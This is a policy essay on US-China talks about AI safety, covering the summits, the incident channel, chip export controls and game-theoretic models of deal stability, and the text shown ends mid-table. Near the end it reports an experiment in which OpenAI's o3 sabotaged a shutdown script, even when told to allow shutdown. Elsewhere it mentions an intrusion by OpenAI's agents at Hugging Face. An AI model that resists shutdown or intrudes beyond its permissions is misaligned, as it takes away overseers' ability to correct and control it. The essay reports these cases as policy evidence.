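Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the US side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, which US officials had said were not up for negotiation.

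The timing can't have helped. A week before the talks, the Commerce Department had revoked licences that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei. On the day of the talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a rise from 25% to 50% on semiconductors. The delegations issued no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar nuclear commitment in 2022, but China's agreement was new. The Lima statement includes no way to verify compliance.

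The dispute over chips had not eased since Geneva. Days before the Lima meeting, Washington ordered TSMC to stop supplying some advanced chips to Chinese customers. In Lima, Xi criticised "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies, but still agreed to the nuclear statement. Washington tightened its chip controls again 16 days later. Beijing retaliated with its restrictions on minerals but did not withdraw the statement.

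Export controls only partly blocked AI cooperation in 2024. They dominated a general conversation about AI, but they did not prevent a promise about nuclear weapons that was unrelated to chips.

### Beijing, May 2026

Before Trump visited Xi in Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, both governments were considering regular talks on AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. The Daily Signal, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Bessent would lead the US side. The South China Morning Post's Amber Wang wrote that the two countries might struggle to agree on military AI.

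China's main aim was probably to keep economic relations calm. A trade truce had been in force since November 2025, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to extend it and prevent new tariffs and export controls.

The dispute over chips was unusually quiet. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States had eased its controls on the H200 and on trade in mid-range chips, while China had suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. Critics in Washington thought the easing went too far. A document published by the Senate Banking Committee criticizes Trump for approving Nvidia's sales to China despite the concerns of senior national security officials.

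Yet the Beijing summit produced less on AI than any later summit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it. Fudan University, however, credited the meeting with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework". The dialogue may have been delayed simply because officials needed time to prepare. By July they were planning one for Xi's visit to Washington, Asia Times reported, though Chinese commentators expected the United States to tighten its controls regardless.

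### The incident channel of September 2026

On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models, and China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later, the Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for talks in New York.

Bessent had said that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and a "bifurcation of our two systems", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. He wanted the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models. The administration had flatly rejected calls from AI companies to slow down. China's foreign ministry had also pushed back against those calls, warning of "fear-mongering", so neither government would ask for a slowdown.

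In New York, the United States proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xi then visited Washington and told Trump on 24 September that the two countries should each use their strengths rather than guard against each other. He also wanted to continue the AI dialogue, keep AI under human control and work together to prevent its misuse, according to Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). The remark about guarding against each other sounds like a complaint about export controls, but Xi did not make the dialogue conditional on their removal.

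The visit produced two results on AI. A White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported both. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua still called it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

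Neither announcement defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. The definition matters for cases like the intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which was alarming for anyone worried about loss of control but not obviously a threat to Chinese national security. Washington would have had no reason to call Beijing about it under a narrow definition, but should have called within hours if the definition was broad.

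Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He thought it could work without strategic trust, because it only requires both sides to admit that they are vulnerable. The companies would also have to take part, because a government can't report an accident it hasn't heard about. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies noted that the private sector was absent from the plan.

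Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases China did not want to answer, and a better definition of an incident would not change that.

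### November 2026, day by day

November was a harder test, because a scandal and a new chip restriction came within days of a summit.

- **10 November.** Bessent gave his New York speech about the AI dialogue without mentioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom the company's board was investigating. The New York Times had reported that Huang had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, according to The Straits Times.
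- **Later that week.** Huang, the industry's best-known critic of chip controls, resigned. Calls for tighter controls grew, as Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, reported.
- **13 November.** The Board of Trade, which the two governments had set up to negotiate tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video.
- **15–16 November.** Washington issued its rule on rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security dated its announcement Sunday the 15th, and the press reported the rule on Monday.
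- **17 November.** China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. It also asked for talks and said that the rule went against agreements between the two leaders.
- **18 November.** Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.
- **19 November.** The two presidents met for about an hour. The chip rule took effect the same day.
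- **20 November.** Bessent announced the understanding on military AI and said that it had "nothing to do with competition".

The scandal may have affected when the rule came out, but officials could hardly have written such a detailed rule in the few days after Huang's resignation. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the scandal, according to AsiaOne.

It is less certain what the presidents agreed about military AI. In Bessent's account, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the first phrase would clearly cover a drone that selects its own target. China's official account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, contains neither promise. In that account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said that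 AI must always remain under human control, but did not mention armed forces.

Trump was vaguer than Bessent. He told NBC News that he and Xi both thought guardrails were good, at least at a minimal level. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the commitment on nuclear weapons. Until Beijing confirms the wider military promise, it is safer to treat it as a US description of a conversation than as an agreement.

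### The same officials handled chips and safety

The organisation of the talks suggests that safety and competition are not being handled separately, though Bessent's remark might imply that they are. The New York meetings in September covered AI, trade and rare earths, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as economic and trade consultations at which the teams "also" discussed AI. Curi and Caputo quote an official who called Bessent and Greer "the point guys on China". The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for the United States, also helped to write the chip rule. Bessent separated the military understanding from competition, but in the same interview he said that Washington had curtailed remote access to chips and that a US lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

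Safety and chips shared a forum and even officials, but the two governments avoided using one issue as leverage in talks on the other. US officials left chip controls out of the discussion of the incident channel, and in Washington the two sides postponed the dispute over technology restrictions until the next round of trade talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). When the new rule came out, Beijing threatened countermeasures but kept the summit and the AI dialogue, whereas in 2022 it had suspended the climate talks over Taiwan.

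Discussing AI and trade in the same forum may have helped keep China's complaint about chip controls from taking over the later talks. At the 2024 Geneva meeting on AI, Chinese diplomats had no other agenda item under which to raise it. In 2026, He Lifeng could raise chips under trade, where China could bargain with rare earths, and keep the issue out of the AI discussion. Nobody involved has confirmed this explanation.

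The arrangement is also risky, because if the trade talks collapse, the people who are supposed to answer an AI alert will have just fallen out with each other. And when China's Commerce Ministry says Washington has broken the leaders' earlier agreements, it gives Chinese officials a reason to doubt the next agreement, whatever its subject.

### How much the talks prove

The table sets the AI results beside the chip measures and two other conditions that could have affected them.

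| Meeting | Chip and model disputes at the time | Trade truce | Leaders met | New commitment on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Washington revokes licences for sales to Huawei and raises the tariff on Chinese chips | No | No | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Washington restricts supplies from TSMC before the meeting and tightens its controls after it | No | Yes | Human control of nuclear use |
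| Beijing, May 2026 | Washington has eased its controls on the H200 | Yes | Yes | None made formal |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | US agencies accuse Chinese companies of distillation | Yes | Yes, in Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Washington restricts rented compute | Yes | Yes | Human involvement in major military operations, by the US account |

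Chip disputes do not predict the results of the talks well. The May 2026 talks, held when the dispute was quietest, produced no formal commitment, while the talks in Lima and Shenzhen each produced one within days of a new restriction. This counts against the strongest version of the spillover claim, that a serious dispute over chips makes any progress on safety impossible.

It is much weaker evidence against the overlap argument, because the two governments have not tried to agree on anything that would be impossible if the argument were correct. The only restraint they have promised concerns the military use of finished systems. No agreement so far limits how many chips a country may have, how large a model it may train or what it may publish, and none requires testing. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow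 AI development. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

A demanding agreement's survival is stronger evidence that chip disputes hardly affect safety cooperation than the survival of an agreement that requires little. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that chip disputes have a strong effect on safety cooperation and that they have almost none. The observer gives a demanding agreement a 30% chance of surviving a month like November 2026 if the effect is strong, and a 90% chance if it is weak. Seeing the agreement survive should then reduce the observer's belief in a strong effect from 50% to 25%. An agreement that requires little would probably survive either way, with a chance of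 perhaps 80% if the effect is strong and 90% if it is weak, so seeing it survive should reduce that belief only to 47%.

The dialogue is also less of an advance on 2024 than it appears. Washington and Beijing held a dialogue that year too, and it failed when the delegations met and found that they wanted to discuss different things. The new agreement is only to hold talks, so it has not yet reached the stage at which the 2024 dialogue failed. The incident channel is new, but its value depends on whether the two governments use it.

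### Why 2026 went better than 2024

One explanation is that the models had become more alarming. Singer points out that by May 2026 Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities. China had also begun to invest more in safety. The Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. At Geneva in 2024, it was the Americans who had asked to discuss such risks in detail. This explains well why both sides are now interested in an exchange about testing, but it can't explain the Lima meeting, which took place before any of these models existed.

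The trade truce is another possible explanation. It gave both governments something to lose, so Beijing had reason to answer the November rule with a conditional threat instead of cancelling a summit it was hosting. The truce had been due to expire that month, and the two governments had extended it only until 10 January 2027. If the truce protected the AI talks, the talks could suffer when it ends, even if nothing about AI has changed. But Biden and Xi reached their agreement in Lima without such a truce, so one isn't always necessary.

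Trump attributes good relations between the two countries to the leaders themselves. He told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A good relationship may well have kept the November dispute from growing, but Biden and Xi still reached the nuclear statement when they were cooler towards each other.

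Lima, Washington and Shenzhen were all meetings between the leaders. Presidents like to have something to announce after a summit, and their officials look for subjects they can agree on. George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that both sides might pick something "relatively easy" to show results. He was talking about farm trade, but a channel with no definition of an incident is also easy to agree on. This would also explain why Geneva, a meeting of officials, ended with nothing.

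The commitments required little sacrifice, which explains their content better than any of these factors. In every case, the two governments agreed to something that did not affect their chips, models or know-how, and left out whatever would have. Requiring little sacrifice was not enough by itself, because the conversation the Americans wanted at Geneva would also have required little of China. The most plausible account is that the truce and alarm about the models made both governments willing to talk about AI, the summits gave them deadlines, and the rivalry confined them to measures that required little sacrifice. Five cases are too few to say how much the truce, the alarm and the summits each contributed.

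### The next meeting, in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the fate of the truce appear to depend on that meeting. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported that Washington had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any progress on AI safety in Miami is therefore likely to come from the two presidents rather than the G20.

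The setting will again be tense, because Congress is moving to add three chip export bills to the annual defence bill. An agreed definition of an incident, with named officials on each side who must answer the other's calls, would be evidence that the safety talks can make progress during a dispute over chips. So would a Chinese decision to keep the channel open if the truce lapses in January. Another general statement in favour of human control would be weaker evidence, because it would add little to what the two governments have already said.

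## Separate tracks, chips for safety, or pressure first

Whatever happens in Miami, Washington will still have to decide what to do with its chip controls while it talks to Beijing about safety. Some US analysts would keep the two subjects separate. Others would tighten the controls until China is willing to accept limits on AI, and a few would ease them in exchange for safety commitments. Some critics find all three approaches too narrow, and others want no agreement at all.

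### Separate tracks

MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test for a short list of dangers. The list includes models that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable models that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. Export controls and Chinese access to the best US models would stay off the agenda. Neither side would offer concessions, and they would not discuss red lines until they had built some trust.

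Their model is the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for wanting this, so neither was making a concession to the other. On this reading, the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce a policy that each already had.

Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of AI because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does, and the most important decisions would be domestic. Talks would still help by spreading good safety methods and showing each side what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume it takes none, which gives them a reason to hurry.

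Sheehan does not expect US officials to take Chinese assurances on trust, but he thinks a detailed conversation about a particular danger usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, likewise holds that the talks require mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. A detailed conversation could also reveal that the other side has done very little, though, which would add to the pressure to race.

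Parallel action is enough only if each government's own interest leads it to take the precautions the other needs. This is plausible for testing, because a country whose model goes wrong will probably suffer first. It is much less plausible for restraint. In the earlier game with a 20% risk of losing control, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does. Two governments following their own interests would then both race, however well they understood each other.

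Sheehan accepts that the approach "might well prove insufficient" and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. That may be difficult, because an agreement with binding limits needs verification methods that take years to prepare. Parallel action would leave more options open if the two countries worked on those methods in the meantime.

### Pressure first

McGuire thinks China will refuse any serious limit as long as it believes it can catch up. He sees three ways to change that. The United States could ease its export controls, let China catch up and hope for good faith. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to have the effect of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could close every loophole in the controls and widen its lead, which he considers the only responsible course.

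On this view, a China that had fallen far behind would fear what US models could do to it. It would therefore accept limits on itself in exchange for even modest limits on the United States. McGuire also expects a weaker China to comply with an agreement, because better US models would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite him as agreeing with them on this. But the two proposals separate different things. McGuire would keep chips off the agenda while Washington continued to tighten China's supply, to pressure Beijing into changing what it would accept in the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would not use safety talks to pursue the aim of the controls, which is to limit what Chinese models can do.

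*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a 2026 opinion piece in Townhall, proposes a variant with a "competition floor". Above the floor, the United States would tighten its controls and compete without restraint. Below it, the two countries would coordinate on weaponised AI and on systems that escape control, however bad their relations became. Mark Beall, who wrote the piece and formerly directed AI strategy at the Pentagon, would start this coordination at once, with a named official on each side, whereas McGuire expects little from the talks until the lead has grown.

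Beall says that the 2024 Geneva talks failed because Washington had no leverage, and that it has some now. This is doubtful, since the chip controls were already 19 months old when the delegations met. His other evidence comes from a visit to China, where advisers and AI lab heads complained about export controls and then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. They may have become more interested in safety because of the controls, or they may have seen talks about risk as a way to get the controls lifted.

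Anthropic also wants the United States to protect its lead in compute so that companies have time for precautions. The company further argued in a May 2026 policy memo that both governments would hesitate to regulate AI if Chinese models caught up, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

How long the pressure could last depends largely on Chinese chip factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates what would happen if Washington strictly enforced its controls on smuggling and rented compute and withdrew its licences for the H200. In 2027 the United States would have 12 times as much AI compute as Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China struggled to make its own chips, but only 5 if it succeeded. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026)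 cites a shorter estimate, that a shortage of compute will stop holding China back within 24 to 36 months. McGuire's plan would have to produce an agreement before then.

The plan could also make the United States less willing to sign. In the earlier safety deal, each government gets 3 per round for complying, 5 for cheating and 1 after a breakdown. If restraint lowers China's payoff by 1 per round because of the rivalry but doesn't affect the United States' payoff, China needs a patience of 0.75 and the United States 0.50. If the two governments are equally patient, the deal holds only if their patience is at least 0.75.

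Pressure makes a breakdown worse for China. If a breakdown gives China a payoff of 0 instead of 1, the patience it needs to sustain the deal falls from 0.75 to 0.60. But a country with a long lead has more to lose from accepting limits. If restraint comes to lower the US payoff by 1 as well, the patience Washington needs rises to 0.75, and the deal is as hard to sustain as before. So pressure helps only if the limits take little from the United States. McGuire speaks of modest limits, and if these lowered the US payoff by 0.4, both countries would need patience of 0.60. A US government 24 months ahead might still see no reason to accept any limits.

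Beijing could also respond to pressure by refusing to talk. Domino Theory quotes the consultant Paul Triolo warning that publicly describing Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see even US proposals to slow down as attempts to contain China. So far, tighter controls have not stopped the two governments from agreeing on an incident channel, but China has not yet accepted the kind of limit the pressure is meant to produce.

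China's position might also change without pressure. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer thinks Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects the rivalry and may change once Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, neither a longer US lead nor a disaster would be necessary.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) accept the use of pressure but argue that Beijing will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that Washington should instead use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat works only if Washington drops it once China agrees, which makes their proposal close to a trade.

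### Chips for safety

Singer uses "chips for safety" to mean a deal in which the United States eases its controls on advanced chips and China promises stronger safety measures. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave the clearest defence of such a deal in an interview with The Wire China. He had supported the controls in 2023 but began to doubt them during an eight-day book tour of China in 2026, when people kept raising AI safety before he did. Friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect no interest in the subject. He admits that his evidence is thin. It amounts to about 30 conversations, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything but accelerate.

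Mallaby wants an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. Both governments would review powerful models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and would stop companies from publishing the weights. He would start talks with the chip controls in place, but would consider loosening or removing them as a "sweetener" if that secured the deal. He thinks the United States would lose little by doing so, because China is only about six months behind despite the controls.

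Mallaby's colleague McGuire replies that the chip shortage will hurt China more as models need more compute. Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School objects to the nuclear comparison because a treaty can define a nuclear weapon much more easily than an unacceptable use of AI.

A 2025 South China Morning Post opinion piece, *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, proposes replacing US chip controls, rather than easing them, with a treaty that puts both countries' computing power under the same supervision. The treaty would restrict AI development only when models came close to posing a global threat, as judged by a network of safety institutes that included China's. This resembles the Australia Group's 1992 promise, except that US chip controls also protect the US lead in AI.

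Singer says that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety cooperation in 2026, as it did in 2024, but says little about why. His main point seems to be that China has begun to take extreme risks seriously for its own reasons, so the United States need not offer it concessions to discuss them. Sheehan argues more fully that the safety of advanced AI is a complicated, changing problem, and that a government that works on it only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only relief from export controls, he would walk away from the talks.

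This argument is strong for safety testing, because a developer rewarded for running tests can run them badly and an outsider will find it hard to tell. The argument is weaker for a ceiling on compute, because an inspector can count chips without knowing why the owner has stayed below the limit.

Without a transfer of chips, the safety deal requires a patience of 0.75 from China and 0.50 from the United States. Suppose that in every round in which both comply, the United States supplies chips that are worth 1 to China and reduce its own payoff by 1 because of the rivalry. China now receives 3 for complying and the United States 2, so China needs a patience of 0.50 and the United States 0.75, and the deal is no easier to sustain. A smaller transfer works better because neither country then needs a patience as high as 0.75.

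| Payment per round | China needs | United States needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Worth 1 to China, costs the United States 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Worth 0.5 to China, costs the United States 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Worth 0.8 to China, costs the United States 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Worth 0.3 to China, costs the United States 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.65 |

If both governments have a patience of 0.65, the deal holds with half the payment but fails with none or all of it. The half payment leaves the total burden unchanged. The total falls only if the chips are worth more to China than the United States loses by supplying them, as in the fourth row.

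It is uncertain how much Beijing values US chips. According to McGuire, Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called US export controls the biggest constraint on China's AI development. Yet Beijing has held back purchases of the H200, which Trump attributed to its wish to develop its own chips, as Fudan University reports. Chinese companies may value the chips highly while the government, which would have to sign the agreement, values them much less. Beijing might value a chip better than the H200 more, but Washington would also give up more by offering it.

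Washington has already shown it will trade access to chips, though not for safety. In August 2025, it let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). When Trump approved sales of the H200 that December, the Carnegie Endowment could see nothing that China had given in return. Washington can now hardly get anything from China for the H200 unless it threatens to withdraw access.

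The payments would also have to continue for as long as the restraint did, because a country that has already received everything loses nothing by cheating. *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Fong and Surti, 2009) analyses repeated payments between players who differ in patience. When both are patient enough, the best outcomes involve full cooperation, with the less patient player making regular payments to the more patient one. Chips for safety would instead compensate China for giving up more by cooperating, but it too would need regular payments.

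Chips are an awkward reward for cooperating on safety. If China cheats and still collects the half payment until someone notices, cheating is worth 5.5 to it, and the patience it needs to keep to the deal rises from 0.625 to about 0.67. Chips already delivered also keep working after the deal collapses, and could help China train the models the deal was meant to prevent.

Renting out compute would avoid this last problem, because the supplier could switch it off. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Washington takes a more transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large US cloud firms. The US advantage in compute then falls to 3 to 5 times by 2030, compared with 5 to 17 times under strict enforcement. The difference shows roughly how much of its lead the US would give up in a generous deal. Beijing might value rented compute less, though, because it could lose access.

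### A wider rapprochement

Robert Wright, who wrote a book on AI called *The God Test*, expects narrow cooperation on AI to fall short even if the United States and China achieve it. In NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he grants that rivals can manage such "surgical collaboration", as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms control agreements. But he thinks the United States and China will have to coordinate their policies in more and more detail as AI advances, which would require deep economic, cultural and scientific ties.

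Those ties would also produce what Wright calls "organic transparency", an informal supplement to inspections. Researchers who visit each other's laboratories and companies that trade with each other learn a good deal about each other's activities. They might notice, for instance, that a group of scientists had stopped publishing or that a customer was buying far more cooling equipment than it needed.

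The proposal depends on ordinary contact revealing what matters. Such contact could expose a large building project but is less likely to expose a training method. US AI companies keep their methods from one another despite sharing a city, a labour market and many of the same investors. The wider relationship would also have to improve first, but many in Washington regard scientific and commercial contact as the way China acquires US technology. Singer calls a grand bargain to ease the whole AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Close ties also give each side more to cut off in a quarrel, as happened when the climate talks were suspended over Taiwan.

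Wright is encouraged that some people who distrust China are changing their minds. He cites Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a hawk, who wants the US government to hold back dangerous models for longer but fears that China would use the delay to get ahead. Harris sees two ways to prevent that: an enforceable treaty or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile acts against China's AI industry that stop short of open war. He thinks a treaty would be very hard to verify but is worth considering because sabotage would be worse, a reason that doesn't depend on US–China relations improving.

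### No agreement

Dodge and Hochberg would rely on denial alone. They say that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it "intends to cheat". They argue that a treaty would slow only the United States, because US courts and regulators would make companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible.

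Harding, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes a milder position. He opposes any agreement that would weaken the chip controls and advises scepticism about guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify. This leaves room for talks, and even for a verifiable agreement, as long as Washington does not loosen the chip controls in return.

Expecting the other side to cheat is a good reason to refuse a limit on compute that inspectors cannot check, but a poor reason to refuse a channel for reporting AI incidents. If China never sent an alert, the United States would know no less than it does now, and it could stop sending its own alerts.

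Denial also does nothing about dangers that begin in the United States. Dodge and Hochberg describe a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Dodge and Hochberg treat such behaviour as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but an American model that resists shutdown is dangerous even if China never obtains it. Developing such models as fast as possible also leaves less time to correct them. So their policy works only if US companies can make powerful AI safe while developing it at full speed. The policy would also weaken over time, since the estimates they cite suggest that control over key supplies will lose half its force in five to ten years.

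In its first years, this policy would look much like McGuire's to the Chinese government, because both would tighten the controls and close the loopholes. But McGuire wants an eventual agreement, and Dodge and Hochberg do not. McGuire's plan depends on China seeing this difference, because China has no reason to accept limits if it expects the pressure to continue whatever it signs.

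## Which AI risks could be handled apart from the rivalry

Even a government that wants to keep AI safety apart from the chip dispute has to decide which risks to discuss. The best candidates are separable ones, where what each side wants does not depend on how the technology contest turns out. Nobody can observe what two governments would want in other circumstances, but five questions about a proposed measure give a good idea:

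1. Does it limit a capability the two countries compete for?
2. Does it reveal know-how that either wants to keep?
3. Does checking it require access to contested hardware?
4. Does the danger come mainly from third parties, such as terrorists or criminals?
5. Would each side take the measure even if the other did not?

A measure is easier to separate from the rivalry if the answers to the first three questions are no and the answers to the last two are yes.

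The questions follow from the safety deal described earlier. Limiting a capability, revealing know-how and letting inspectors into a data centre all raise *k*, the amount that complying sets a government back in the rivalry. If the danger comes from third parties, a government has less reason to mind that its rival becomes safer too. If each side would take the measure anyway, neither gains more by cheating than by complying, so the deal holds however impatient the two governments are.

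### Eight measures

The answers in the table are judgements, and several depend on how negotiators would write the measure.

| Measure | Limits a contested capability? | Reveals know-how? | Checks need contested hardware? | Danger mainly from third parties? | Each would do it alone? | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Somewhat | No | No, but they would need access to weapons | No | Partly | Partly |
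| Incident notification | No | A little | No | Partly | No, but each would if the other did | Mostly |
| Preventing biological misuse by non-state actors | Screening DNA orders: no. Model safeguards: somewhat | A little | Screening: no. Safeguards: sometimes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
| Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled cyberattack | Repairing software: a little. Limiting attacks: yes | Somewhat | No | Partly | Repairs: often. Limits: no | Partly |
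| Shared testing methods | No | Somewhat | No, if each tests its own models | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Thresholds for releasing open weights | Yes, mainly for China | A little | No | Yes | No | Barely |
| Limits on frontier training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Human control over the use of nuclear weapons is the clearest case of an AI safety issue that the United States and China could handle apart from their rivalry. The danger comes from their own arsenals, but each country has its own reasons to keep the promise to maintain that control.

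Keeping humans involved in other military decisions is harder because speed is an advantage in battle. An air defence system that waits for a person to approve every shot may lose to one that doesn't. But a person can decide whether to begin an operation without slowing the weapons down once it has started. The promise would therefore slow the military only slightly if "major" refers to that decision, and much more if it covers everything that follows.

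Incident notification requires little more than some confidence that the other country will take part, because once both are sending alerts, neither gains by stopping.

The talks surrounding the alerts may reveal more than the alerts themselves. Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that dialogue shows Washington where China is going with AI. She added that without it the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a good reason for Washington to hold talks, but it also gives Beijing good reason to say little in them.

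Shared testing methods are useful only if each country wants to use them. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites a finding by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year. Some of the others may test in private, but better methods will not help any that do not test until Beijing or their customers give them a reason to start.

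Testing is also harder to separate from the rivalry if it requires access to the other side's models. Chinese researchers consider such access necessary for a meaningful safety assessment, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Whether a measure limits a contested capability probably matters more than any other question in the table. Thresholds for open weights get favourable answers to three of the other questions. The main concern is criminals and terrorists, and anyone can see whether a company has published a model. Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, sees a converging interest in overseeing the most capable open-weight models. But Chinese companies compete by publishing weights, and this one unfavourable answer can outweigh the three good ones. Limits on frontier training restrict a contested capability most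 directly, and they also do badly on the other four questions.

### What the two countries' documents have in common

Another way to choose topics is to look for concerns the two countries already share. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, using 44 policy and company documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people.

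The researchers read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic, then resolved their own disagreements through discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed; "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences; and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different concerns.

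| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, bringing companies, experts and officials together |
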